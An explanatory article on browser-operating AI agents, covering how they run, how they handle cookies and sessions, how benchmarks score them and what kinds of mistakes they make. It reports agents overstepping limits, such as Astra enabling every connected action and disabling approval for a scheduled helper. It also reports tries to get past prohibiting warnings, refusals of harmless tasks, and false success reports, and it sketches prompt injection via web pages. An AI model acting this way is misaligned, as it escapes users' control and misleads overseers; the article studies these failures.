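# Browser-operating AI agents: what they do unsupervised and the risks of acting on websites

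## How a browser agent works and where it runs

A browser agent is an AI system that operates web pages for a user. It reads a page, clicks or types something, reads the result, and continues until the task is done or it needs the user's help. People use them to book tables, fill in forms, compare products, sort email and buy things. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released Operator, an early browser agent for consumers, in January 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the search company Perplexity now offer browser assistants too.

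Programs that drive a browser are much older than browser agents built on language models. Software testers have long written scripts that press a specific button on a page, and such a script breaks when someone redesigns the page. With a browser agent, the user describes the result they want, and the language model works out the clicks from whatever page loads. This suits the open web, where shops lay out their checkouts differently, but it also means that nobody has decided in advance what the program will do.

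A browser agent can take consequential actions, which are steps that change something outside the browser, such as a purchase, a sent message or a deletion. A wrong click can therefore do harm directly, while a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it. Some agents also run unattended. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the product, sorted the dangers by who is at fault: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a mistake, or a website that works against the user. The last two can do damage even when the user's request is harmless, such as buying headphones.

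### The observe-reason-act loop

The software around the model captures the current page and passes it to the model. The model reasons about what is on the page and what remains to be done, then outputs one action, such as clicking at a certain point, typing, scrolling or going to a new address. The software carries out that action and captures the page again, and the cycle repeats. OpenAI described Operator's model as continuing until it judges the task complete or needs the user, for instance to enter login details or solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep automated visitors out. In one set of Operator tests, OpenAI allowed up to 400 steps per attempt.

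Operator worked from screenshots alone, with a cursor and a keyboard. OpenAI used supervised learning to teach the model to read a screen and press the right button, and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward, to teach it to reason, correct its errors and cope with surprises. Working from screenshots made it unreliable at copying text exactly. In one test, Operator had to find a genetic sequence in a public archive and report its first 60 letters. It reached the right page in all ten attempts but never got the letters right, because it misread or miscounted them. When it had to copy a long password-like string, it almost always read the characters off the screen, where a person would have copied and pasted them.

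The alternative is to give the model the page's underlying structure, the nested list of headings, links, fields and buttons from which the browser draws the page. The model then gets the exact text and the exact elements to click or fill in, along with much that a person looking at the screen would not see. Current products mix the two approaches. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, the guide to a browser add-on for the company's coding and work agent, lists both page text and screenshots among the agent's inputs. The add-on also requests access to Chrome's page debugger, an interface that developers use to inspect and control pages.

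In a newer arrangement, an agent calls a website's functions directly instead of clicking buttons. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes WebMCP, a proposed web standard that lets sites offer these functions to AI agents. A shop could offer "search the catalog" as a function, and the agent would call it without looking for the search box. Each function works only while the page that offers it is open.

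Suppose a user with an account at a large online shop types "buy headphones under $100". The first screenshot shows an empty tab, so the model navigates to the shop. It clicks the search box on the front page, and on the next turn it types "headphones" and presses Enter. The results include some advertisements. The model sets the price filter, opens one product, scrolls through the description and customer reviews, then goes back and opens another. It adds this second pair to the basket at $89. The next screenshot shows a panel offering a two-year warranty, which the model closes. The checkout page already shows the user's address and the last digits of a saved card, and shipping brings the total to $97. The only click left is the one that places the order. OpenAI's policy for Operator used almost the same example, buying a pair of shoes, and required a safeguard at exactly this point.

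The four-word request didn't specify the shop, the type of headphones, whether a refurbished pair would do, or whether the $100 covers shipping. The agent has to settle these details, and most of the information it has comes from web pages, where the content is written by the shop, its advertisers, and strangers who left reviews.

### Why the request and the page arrive together

A language model retains nothing on its own between turns of the loop, so the software has to supply everything it needs in a single input each turn. The context window limits the length of that input. For a browser agent, the input contains the maker's standing instructions, the user's request, a record of the steps so far and the latest page. The Codex extension can also use saved memories if the user has switched them on.

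When the agent compares two pairs of headphones, the model receives the instruction "buy headphones under $100" and several thousand words of product copy and reviews as one sequence. The software can label which parts came from the user and which from a website, and makers train their models to respect the difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the company's flagship model, describes training against an automated attacker for this purpose. But the model's ability to keep the two apart is a learned tendency. A well-written conventional program stores a customer's review as data and cannot execute it, whereas a language model processes the review with the same mechanism it uses for instructions. The Operator card defined prompt injection as a model following untrusted instructions "appearing somewhere in its input". OpenAI advises users of the extension to treat page content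 as untrusted.

The context window is also finite, so the record of a long task can outgrow it. The software then has to condense older steps into summaries, which can leave out a limit the user mentioned only once, at the beginning.

### Cookies, signed-in sessions and origins

By default, a web server doesn't link one page request to the next. After a site checks a user's password, it sends the browser a cookie, a small piece of text that the browser returns with every later request. This creates a signed-in session, in which the site relies on the cookie alone to identify the user. Notebookcheck, a technology site, points out that such a cookie gives access to an account without the password or the second factor, the code that many sites send to a phone. When OpenAI wound down one of its browsers, it told administrators to have users treat cookie and session files as sensitive data.

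A browser agent does not need to know the user's password for a site if its browser already holds a live session there. The browser sends the user's cookie with the agent's clicks, so a shop processes the agent's order as the user's own. The same holds for mail, a company's customer database and a bank.

Browsers tell websites apart by origin, the combination of scheme (such as HTTP or its encrypted version, HTTPS), host (the site's name) and port (a number that identifies the service on that host). The shop and the mailbox have different origins, so the browser stops each site's pages from reading the other's data. But an agent that reads both pages puts the contents of both in one context window.

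Agent makers use a coarser unit when they ask for permission. The Codex extension asks before it works with a new website, which it identifies by host alone. Approval therefore covers everything on that host, whoever wrote it. For example, a user who approves a shop's website also lets the agent read the customer reviews there.

### Three places to run

The sessions an agent can use depend on whose browser it operates. Three arrangements are on the market, and OpenAI sells all of them.

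With a remote browser, the agent works on a computer in the provider's data center. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes one that belongs to ChatGPT Work, the mode of ChatGPT for longer tasks. This browser has its own cookies and sessions and cannot access the open tabs, history, saved passwords, extensions or logins in the user's own browser, so the agent starts without access to any of the user's accounts. When the agent reaches a login page, it pauses, and a second model checks the login request for signs of phishing. The user then types the password into a separate form that sends it straight to the remote browser, so the agent's model does not see it. The session stays alive for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it.

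An earlier version of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* said that saved cookies would not let the browser sign in to websites at launch. The remote browser can now use saved logins, so it can order headphones from the user's account as well as look them up. It becomes signed in to more accounts as it is used, and it keeps working after the user closes the laptop or switches off the phone, stopping only when it needs information, a login or a confirmation. Notebookcheck complains that the session now runs on a machine the user cannot see. OpenAI lets the user take control of the remote browser from a phone or computer, but by default nobody is watching. Some websites also block automated visitors, so a task can fail in the remote browser on a site that works normally on the user's own computer.

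A browser built into an app runs on the user's machine but keeps its data separate from the user's normal browser. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends it for public pages and for work that the user wants to keep inside the app, where user and agent see the same page. The ChatGPT browser does not use the Chrome profile, which holds a person's cookies, history and settings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar browser in Claude Cowork, its product for longer office tasks, but there the user can undo the separation in a few clicks. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* explains that the browser, when first opened, offers to import cookies from the user's normal one, site by site, with every listed site already selected. The app labels banking, email and sign-in providers and lists them first so that the user can deselect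 them, but a user who accepts the default selection imports cookies from every listed site. Whatever the user signs in to stays available to Claude in later sessions on that computer.

An agent that runs as an extension, an add-on to the user's everyday browser, can use every site where the user is already signed in; OpenAI names LinkedIn, Salesforce, Gmail and internal company tools. Chrome's installation prompt for the Codex extension may include permission to read and change all data on all websites, to read and change browsing history on all the user's signed-in devices, to manage downloads and bookmarks, and to communicate with other programs on the computer. OpenAI limits how the agent uses these permissions. For example, the user gets a prompt for each new site and a separate request each time the agent tries to use the browsing history, and must switch on a setting before the agent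 can upload files. The company advises users to keep secrets out of browser tasks unless the task requires them and the user is present to review each prompt.

For the headphones order, the accounts the agent can reach depend on where it runs. In the extension, the user is already logged in to the shop, the card is on file, and the user's mailbox may be open in another tab. In the built-in browser, access depends on what the user imported, perhaps months ago. In the remote browser, the user has to deliberately provide the shop login, and on first use that may be the only account there.

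Access alone is not enough to rank the three architectures by safety. The extension has the most access, but it often works while its owner is at the computer. The remote browser starts with the least, but people most readily leave it unattended. The differences in access also shrink with use, because both of the separate browsers keep the sessions they acquire. After a year of errands, a remote browser could hold the user's shop, utility, accounting and travel logins. The agent's access then depends less on the architecture than on whether anyone has ever cleared the cookies.

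### From Operator to an extension in Chrome

OpenAI's products have moved steadily toward working in the user's own accounts. Operator launched on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for Pro subscribers in the United States. It used a remote browser and a version of GPT-4o with extra training for computer use. On 23 May 2025, OpenAI replaced that model with one built on o3, its reasoning model at the time, and trained it further on when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse (OpenAI, 2025). The version for outside developers stayed on GPT-4o.

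On 17 July 2025 Operator became part of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) presented an agent with "its own computer", which could plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* reported that it could also connect to services such as Gmail and GitHub. Users could log in to websites through a special browser view. When a connected app can do the job, ChatGPT may use it instead of opening the web page.

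Atlas, a complete browser built around ChatGPT, followed on 21 October 2025, at first only for Apple computers. New users could import their bookmarks, saved passwords and history, and paying subscribers could use a preview of its agent mode, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would merge Atlas, the ChatGPT desktop app and Codex, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reports, and Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directed Atlas users to the desktop app and the Chrome extension.

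A Chrome extension for Codex came out on 7 May 2026, and on 15 October OpenAI extended the idea to ordinary ChatGPT users. In Chat, the plain conversation mode, ChatGPT can now read the open tabs. Engadget's *ChatGPT can now look at your Chrome tabs to do tasks* (2026) gives the example of comparing three couches on three tabs by size, price, delivery time and return policy. In Work, it can also act on the tabs, including by sending messages, submitting forms and downloading files. The extension also runs in Edge, Brave and Opera. Engadget and IBTimes Australia report that it is open to every plan, including free ones, though Infobae's *ChatGPT ya puede leer y controlar las pestañas abiertas en Chrome* (2026) adds that OpenAI is rolling it out gradually by plan, region and device. The extension's Chrome store page listed about 7 or 8 million users in October. NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Can Now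 Fill Out Forms And Send Messages In Chrome* (2026) cites one of OpenAI's own sample requests, in which ChatGPT is told to fill in a registration form and "stop before submitting".

Anthropic's counterpart is Claude in Chrome, an extension that works on the page the user has open, with the accounts the user has signed in to. It asks permission before it acts on a site for the first time, blocks some high-risk sites and compares each action with the user's request. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes a looser setting that turns off the permission requests and the automatic checks. Even with the safeguards on, Anthropic strongly advises against using either of its browser products for financial accounts, medical information or other people's personal data.

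Google has the advantage of owning Chrome. Its Gemini assistant works across several tabs in Chrome and connects to Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, as Infobae notes. РБК-Україна's *Перебрав контроль над Chrome* (2026) likens OpenAI's October update to Gemini's "auto browse" function. Perplexity makes its own browser, Comet, an approach OpenAI has given up. Microsoft builds its Copilot assistant into Edge.

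### Dots

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra without waiting for a request. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser. According to an appendix that OpenAI added to the Astra system card the same day, a dot uses connected apps, handles recurring work, often delegates parts of it to subagents (further copies of the agent), and follows up with the user through ChatGPT, text message, email and Slack. A time-budget setting guides how long it works. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the user gives the dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own. At launch, dots were available to adults on the Pro and Business Premium plans, except Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Enterprise customers got them as a beta that is off by default.

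A dot works in a remote browser that stays on. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots* describes an isolated virtual machine that is separate from the user's laptop unless the user grants access. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* reports that a dot signs in to websites with saved passwords without exposing them to the model. It also reports that a dot with no task can research in the background through connected apps, but cannot send messages, change anything in those apps or control its browser. A request to watch for a good price on headphones is a task, so that limit does not apply, and the dot may still be running after the user has forgotten about it.

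OpenAI tested how this persistence affects the model's behavior in simulated workplaces. In one evaluation, something changed partway through a task, such as when someone withdrew a permission. Dots adapted correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the change of permission was explicit. In another evaluation, which used warnings that prohibit an action, Astra tried to get past the warning in 17.2 percent of runs with a simulated time budget of four minutes and in 15.0 percent with a budget of a year. The length of the time budget therefore seems to matter little there, though OpenAI cautions that the model may have engaged less with the one-year version.

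The number of tasks mattered more. OpenAI gave dots a first task, then five or ten related ones, then a last one, all in the same environment, and changed what the agent was allowed to do, sometimes without saying so. No run produced a severe breach, but dots went beyond their task in smaller ways in 8.6 percent of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7 percent of runs with ten. For instance, they carried information from one job into an unrelated one or edited a shared document. OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, and they cover office work in general rather than browsing. Even the longest runs had only twelve tasks, which is not many for an agent meant to be left running.

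## What browser agents can finish without help

Calling a browser agent "unsupervised" can mean that it is able to finish a task alone, that the product lets it act without approval, or that nobody is watching it. Any one of these can be true without the others. OpenAI trained Operator to refuse banking transactions and other high-stakes requests, and in one test set it refused 94 percent of them, whether or not it could have carried them out. On email sites, Operator paused when the user left the page, although it was able to continue. An agent can also work overnight with nobody watching and fail to finish its task.

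Researchers measure ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The same model's scores can vary widely between benchmarks. Steel's *Browser Agent Leaderboards*, a vendor's collection of published scores, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 93.0 percent on one web benchmark, while *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 6.5 percent on another. Either score is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of site the agent worked on, how the testers judged the result, and whether half-finished work earned credit.

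### Scoring a web task

A researcher who wants to test an agent on online shopping can build a copy of a shop or send the agent to a real one. WebArena, an early benchmark, has 812 tasks on five websites that the researchers host themselves. A copy stays the same between runs, the agent can place orders without charging anyone, and the researcher can check the shop's database afterwards for changes. But copies leave out redesigns, slow pages and the checks that real sites run on automated visitors. Online-Mind2Web, a later benchmark, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Live sites change, so a task that was possible in March may be impossible in June. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a paper on training agents, reports some precautions: refreshing time-sensitive tasks before testing, running each model three times and averaging the scores.

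On a copied site, a script can check the final state, for example whether the order table contains the right item and address. Scripts are consistent, but they reject correct results that their author did not foresee. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks and judged that 15.3 percent were scored incorrectly (95 percent confidence interval 10.4 to 22.0). In 16 cases the agent had done the task and the checker rejected it, and in seven the task itself was broken. WebArena's checkers rejected acceptable work in five of 23 cases. Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so they did not measure how many recorded successes were wrong.

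On a live shop, the researcher cannot check the result in the database, so a judge, usually another language model, reads the agent's screenshots and answer and gives an opinion on whether it succeeded. *WebFovea* (2026) describes one such judge that agrees with human experts 91.2 percent of the time. Agreement rates can mislead, though, when most runs fail. The judge that Zhang and colleagues built agreed with human reviewers on 93 percent of runs by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and on 85 percent of runs by GPT-5.4. The reviewers passed only 8.5 percent of the GPT-5.4 runs, so a judge that failed every run would have agreed with them 91.5 percent of the time. The actual judge passed 6.5 percent of those runs, which is still close to the reviewers' rate.

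An agent's own report that it has finished a task is weak evidence that it has. *WebPageBench* (2026) presents a system in which the test site logs every event, and visitors can see an agent report success beside a list of the task conditions that no event satisfied.

An agent's score also depends on whether partly completed tasks earn credit. Suppose a tester checks ten things about a headphones order, and the agent gets nine right but sends the parcel to an old address. The agent scores 0.9 with partial credit and zero if only full completion counts. *RSIAgent* (2026) scores each task from 0 to 1, then defines the partial score as 100 times the average task score and the full score as the percentage of tasks completed perfectly. An agent that completes half its tasks perfectly and earns nothing on the rest gets 50 on both measures, while one that gets halfway through every task has a partial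 score of 50 and a full score of 0.

Full completion is closer to what a user wants from an unsupervised agent, since a half-finished booking is useless, but it treats a missing detail like a total failure. *Odysseys* (2026), which sets 200 long tasks on the live web, calls pass-or-fail scoring inadequate for tasks of that length and grades each one on an average of 6.1 criteria.

### From WebArena to Online-Mind2Web

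Operator's early benchmark scores looked strong. *Autonomous Web Navigation on WebArena 812 tasks*, on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, lists it at 58.1 percent. The top entry there had reached 71.2 percent by January 2026. Wizwand's *Web Navigation on WebVoyager (test)* lists the model behind Operator at 87 percent on WebVoyager, where agents look up information on 15 live sites.

Success rates were lower in stricter tests on live websites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) introduced the Online-Mind2Web benchmark and had people evaluate the results. Most agents completed only about 30 percent of the tasks, although most of the tasks are short. According to *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026), 226 of the 300 take a person ten steps or fewer. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a Princeton project that runs agents itself instead of collecting developers' claims, tested 12 language models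 on the same benchmark. GPT-5 had the highest score, 42.3 percent.

Steel now lists scores of 97.0 percent for a commercial agent called Browser Use Cloud and 90.5 percent for a system built on Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models probably explain some of the rise, but Steel's *Online-Mind2Web* page warns that scores depend heavily on whether people, the benchmark's own judge model or a custom judge did the marking. Scores for similarly named agents can also differ widely. *BrowserForge* (2026) gives 30.0 percent for Browser Use, the open-source framework, on the same 300 tasks. Princeton's *Online Mind2Web* page does not provide a check on the scores above 90 percent. It says the project has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability.

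### Buying and booking on live sites

Most live-web benchmarks test only whether agents can find information. Zhang and colleagues tested agents on 153 everyday tasks, such as making purchases, booking reservations and applying for jobs, across 144 real websites. A person first went through each task, and the researchers noted the network request that would submit the order or form. When an agent sent that request, their software blocked it before it reached the site and saved a copy for grading. This let agents use the real websites up to the final step without submitting real orders or forms.

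Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing 33.3 percent of tasks, ahead of Qwen 3.5 at 26.1 percent and GLM-5 at 24.2 percent. Sonnet's completion rate ranged from 50 percent on finance and academic tasks to 11.1 percent on tasks for software developers. Websites' defenses against bots stopped many runs. In other runs, the model refused a harmless request for safety reasons or stopped before the final transaction.

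Those scores don't measure ability alone, because a model trained to hesitate over purchases fails a task that it might have been able to finish. Zhang and colleagues also ran all eight models in the same software, OpenClaw, while the 93.0 percent for GPT-5.4 came from OpenAI's own computer-use tools. The refusals, the different software, and the difference between looking something up and submitting a form may each explain part of the gap between 93.0 and 6.5 percent.

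Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CAP*, chose tasks that cross several live websites, such as picking a laptop by filtering one shop's range, checking stock at others and watching video reviews. On 198 of these tasks, the best system, Manus, fully completed 8.0 percent. Twelve computer science graduate students, with an hour per task, fully completed 10.0 percent. These similar scores do not put Manus near human ability, because full completion required meeting every criterion and people usually failed by missing one requirement in a long list. With partial credit, the students scored 35.0 percent and most agents scored between 15 and 25 percent. Perplexity's Comet scored 48.0 percent, well above the students, yet fully completed only 6.0 percent. Its answers were more than ten times as long as most of the others, and Xu and colleagues suspect that it did the intermediate work correctly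 but failed to combine it into an answer that met every requirement.

*CAP* appeared in August 2026 but tested the commercial products in November and December 2025. Neither *CAP* nor *ClawBench* includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, so both describe live-web performance from at least one model generation ago.

### OSWorld 2.0 and the newest models

More evidence on recent models comes from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of whole-computer use from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim, which requires reading the company's rules, matching receipts in an inbox to bank charges, and revising the claim when a new message arrives midway. The test includes copies of 31 websites, but many tasks happen in spreadsheets, video editors or engineering software. Agents can also take shortcuts that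 a web page does not offer. GPT-5.5 spent 78 percent of its effort on code, files and direct calls to programs.

The tasks in the original OSWorld take a person about two minutes, and agents have little room left to improve on them. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results, showed Claude Fable 5 scoring 86.0 percent in August 2026.

On the new version, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6 percent in June, and OpenAI claimed 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra in its September launch announcement. These scores use different measures. The 20.6 percent is full completion, the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passed, and tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The 72.6 percent is partial credit. Opus 4.8 scored 54.8 percent by that measure, so the gap between the models is about 18 points rather than 52.

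The remaining 18 points do not reflect a clean comparison either. XLANG Lab ran Opus 4.8 on all 108 tasks in the June release. OpenAI ran Astra itself, using only the tasks in the August release that work without internet access. *RSIAgent* puts that subset at 82 tasks. According to Steel, the August release changed both the tasks and the grading. OpenAI's launch table has no full-completion figure for Astra.

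| Model | Tasks | Source of the result | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All 108, June release | *OSWorld 2.0* | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Offline subset, August release | OpenAI | None given | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Offline subset, August release | Benchmark's authors, via OpenAI | None given | 70.2% |

The last two rows are a fairer comparison, and Astra leads by only 2.4 points. Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, has an *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard with full-completion figures for other recent models. Its top entry, Opus 5 at maximum effort, fully completed less than half of the tasks (44.3 percent) and earned 77.7 percent partial credit. The same model at the same effort setting appears again further down, without explanation, with 31.4 percent full completion and 68.3 percent partial credit. That 13-point difference in full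 completion is larger than many of the gaps between competing models.

Snorkel's figures also provide a partial check on developers' own scores. Snorkel lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 62.7 percent partial credit, close to the 62.6 percent that OpenAI published at the model's launch, according to Steel. Snorkel is a partner in the benchmark, so its check is not fully independent. Which model looks best still depends partly on the measure, since Epoch AI, a research organization, charts full completion, while Steel ranks by partial credit.

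OpenAI has also stressed speed. The company's president said that Astra fills in forms and moves across web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). Forlini described the demonstration video as seamless, "albeit staged". In OpenAI's simulation, Astra took about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, down from 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

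If every step has to succeed and errors are independent, an agent that gets 99 percent of steps right has a 0.99^n chance of finishing a task of n steps. That is about 90 percent for 10 steps, 61 percent for 50, and 37 percent for 100. To finish 50-step tasks nine times out of ten, the agent would need to get about 99.8 percent of steps right, or make one error in roughly 475 steps.

The same calculation can be reversed to estimate the success rate per step from the share of tasks completed. With single actions, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task on OSWorld 2.0 and fully completed 13.9 percent of the tasks, which implies about 99.4 percent success per step under the same assumptions. This estimate is crude because the tasks differ in length, but it shows how an agent can perform nearly every step well and still fail most tasks.

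An error doesn't always ruin the task, because the agent can sometimes repair it. If an agent makes an error on 1 percent of steps but notices and repairs half of those errors, only 0.5 percent of steps do lasting damage, and its chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 61 to 78 percent. If it repairs four errors in five, the chance is 90 percent. Repair is possible only when the step is reversible: the agent can take the wrong headphones out of the basket, but it cannot recall an email that someone has read. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that every model spent less than 7 percent of its effort on recovery and repair. Agents sometimes noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway.

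An early error can also affect the rest of a task. An agent that misreads a budget on step three may carry out every later step correctly and still buy the wrong thing. In one OSWorld 2.0 task about purchase orders, messages that change the rules arrive while the agent is working. Once an agent had built an early decision into its plan, it often failed to correct the order in response to later messages.

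Failures also cluster in particular tasks. If an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and gets 98 percent of steps right on the other half, it still averages 99 percent per step. But it finishes 68 percent of 50-step tasks, compared with 61 percent for an agent with the same average whose errors are independent. A second attempt helps it less, however. With two tries, its chance of at least one success rises to 80 percent, compared with 84 percent for the agent with independent errors. In the extreme case, a website that blocks the agent will block it on every try.

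Agents complete fewer tasks as the tasks get longer. On OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed 20 to 24 percent. On tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, no model completed more than 10 percent, and on longer tasks every model in the comparison scored zero. But length is only part of the explanation. Of the tasks people can do in under half an hour, 44.4 percent were still hard for the agents. Xu and colleagues likewise found no steady relation between a task's score and the number of difficult interactions in it. A single chart that the agent could not read was enough to make it fail an otherwise simple task.

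### What still goes wrong

Agents do best on short tasks where the page is mostly text and the user has given all the necessary details. Operator could already do a fair number of these tasks in January 2025. In OpenAI's tests, it logged in to a supplier's website with the tester's credentials and reached the upload page in all ten attempts. It registered with a cloud provider and started a rented machine in six of ten attempts, and in eight of ten with more detailed instructions.

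Awkward controls are a common cause of failure. Xu and colleagues scored agents from 0 to 1 and recorded 0.11 for choosing a date range, 0.09 for recognizing whether part of a page is expanded, and zero for reading values off charts and tables. Google Flights, with its calendars and filters, was among the hardest websites (0.05). Wikipedia and AccuWeather, where the answer is usually in plain text, were among the easiest, but agents still scored only 0.13 and 0.14 on them. These figures come mainly from late-2025 systems. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 92.7 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating controls on crowded professional screens, against 76.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer agents should therefore miss fewer buttons, but they may not be better at reading graphs, which is a different skill.

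An agent that works from screenshots can also miss moving elements, because each screenshot is a few seconds old by the time the agent acts. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a promotional pop-up drifts across a hotel booking page. People close it easily, but the close button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

*An Illusion of Progress?* found that agents also mishandled numbers and dates in requests. For example, an agent asked to find headphones under $100 that arrive by Friday might miss the price limit or the deadline. The agents explored websites too little and relied too much on keyword search.

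Sometimes an agent should ask for help. In weaker runs of an OSWorld 2.0 task about a visa document, the agent submitted an incomplete application when it should have asked the user for missing financial records. That benchmark includes a simulated user who can reply, but many tests don't. In the *Fara-1.5* experiments, the software answered every question from the agent with a fixed message telling it to continue without inventing facts or crossing a critical point. Such a test measures whether an agent can finish alone, but gives it no credit for recognizing when it should ask for help.

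### Logins, CAPTCHAs and blocked agents

Some tasks fail even though the agent makes no mistake. The website may require an account, show a CAPTCHA, or block automated visitors. In one AssistantBench run that Dong and colleagues examined, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo, switched to Google, and met a CAPTCHA. The benchmark recorded this as a failure by the agent. Of the 23 AssistantBench failures they checked, five came from broken tasks like this one.

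Zhang and colleagues observed that agents can also be recognized by their behavior, because they type unnaturally and lack human mouse movements. A more capable language model would not necessarily pass a check for these signs.

Benchmark designers remove many of these obstacles before testing. Xu and colleagues started with 139 popular websites and dropped 31 that block automated access or require a login. Zhang and colleagues kept the bot defenses but left out tasks that need a code sent to a phone or a check of government ID. For *Fara-1.5*, the researchers used a hosted browser service that sites block less often, then repeated the blocked tasks without it. XLANG Lab built copies of websites partly to avoid these obstacles.

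These choices make sense for comparing models, but they make the scores higher than a user would get across all the sites they use. The difference is probably larger for a remote browser than for an extension in the user's own browser. If a site requires a code from the user's phone while the user is asleep, the task stops until the user wakes up.

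## Wrong purchases, misdirected messages and other mistakes

An agent fails a benchmark task whether it gives up or does the wrong thing, but doing the wrong thing is much worse for the user. If the agent gives up on the headphones order, the user has lost some time, whereas if it orders the wrong pair, the user has also spent $97 and has to wait for the shop to take the headphones back.

A mistake is a harmful action that the user did not intend and no outsider induced. The harm can be small, and it can fall on someone other than the user, such as a colleague whose salary details go to the wrong address. An agent that orders the wrong headphones because it misread a price has made a mistake, but if it orders the same headphones because a seller planted an instruction in a review, that is an attack.

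OpenAI's Operator card separates mistakes from attacks less strictly and introduces prompt injection as the last category of model mistake. Separating them helps because an error rate measured on ordinary web pages can't predict how an agent will behave when an attacker keeps adjusting a page until something works.

### Misreading, misunderstanding and overstepping

Agents can misread the pages they browse. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator to look for a cheaper internet plan in his Comcast account, and it reported one for $13 a month. He was paying $68, so he checked the page and found that the plan cost $13 less than his current one. Operator had missed the minus sign. When Fowler asked for the full price with taxes and fees, Operator got the total right. It also found in the fine print that the price would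 rise by $16 after an introductory period, which made the plan a bad deal. Fowler caught the misreading because $13 was implausible, and he might not have questioned a more believable wrong price, such as $58.

An agent can also read every page correctly but misunderstand the request. Suppose the user who typed "buy headphones under $100" wanted a wireless pair. The agent could stay within the price limit, and the user did authorize a purchase, but the agent could still buy a wired pair.

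Overstepping is a separate kind of mistake, in which the agent takes a step that nobody authorized, even if it understood the page and the request. For example, a user asks the agent to compare headphones and it buys a pair. In its Astra system card, OpenAI attributes most misbehavior in coding work to the model being too eager to complete the task and reading instructions permissively, as if everything the user has not clearly prohibited were allowed.

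One of OpenAI's examples comes from a simulation that replayed employees' past coding tasks. A user asked for a helper that would run every hour, fix failing code checks and merge the results once certain conditions were met. Astra built the helper, switched on every action available in its chat, source-control and task-tracking connections, and turned off approval for individual actions. It then published and scheduled the helper. A benchmark that checks only whether the helper works would pass this run, even though the helper now runs unattended with permissions the user never discussed.

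These errors need different remedies. Better vision helps an agent that misreads minus signs, and asking the user would have settled whether the headphones should be wireless. Neither would reliably stop an agent that understands the task but treats anything useful as permitted.

### Size of harm and ease of reversal

In its rules for Operator, OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo it. It split buying shoes, for example, into searching, going to the checkout and completing the purchase. Searching for the wrong shoes does no harm, but buying them could "inconvenience and frustrate the user", so only the purchase needed a safeguard. The rules treated sending emails and deleting calendar events the same way as purchases. OpenAI judged buying or selling stocks too risky and barred Operator from the whole task.

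The same document describes a typo in a sent email as a very minor mistake and the transfer of a large sum to the wrong party as a severe one. Severe mistakes aren't always harder to undo than minor ones. The typo is permanent but hardly matters. Deleting a folder of family photographs matters a great deal, but the owner can restore it in seconds if the storage service has a recycle bin.

Mistakes can also become harder to undo over time. A shopper can often cancel an order for the wrong shoes within the hour, but a day later the shoes may have shipped, and the shopper then has to return them on the shop's terms. A reminder set for the wrong day is easy to correct until the right day has passed. When an agent runs unattended, the time for an easy correction can run out before anyone checks what it did.

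### Operator's 100-prompt test

Before it added safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator's model on 100 prompts that resembled the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The testers found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. OpenAI classed the other five as irreversible to some degree or possibly severe:

- an email that went to the wrong recipient
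- two cases in which the model wrongly removed email labels in bulk
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- a food delivery order with the wrong item.

Only the food order cost money. The reminder could have done the most damage, although creating a calendar entry looks like one of the safer things an agent can do. Removing a label doesn't delete messages, but the mailbox owner may have no record of which messages had it. OpenAI doesn't sort the errors by cause. The agent could have ordered the wrong dish because it misread the menu or misunderstood the request.

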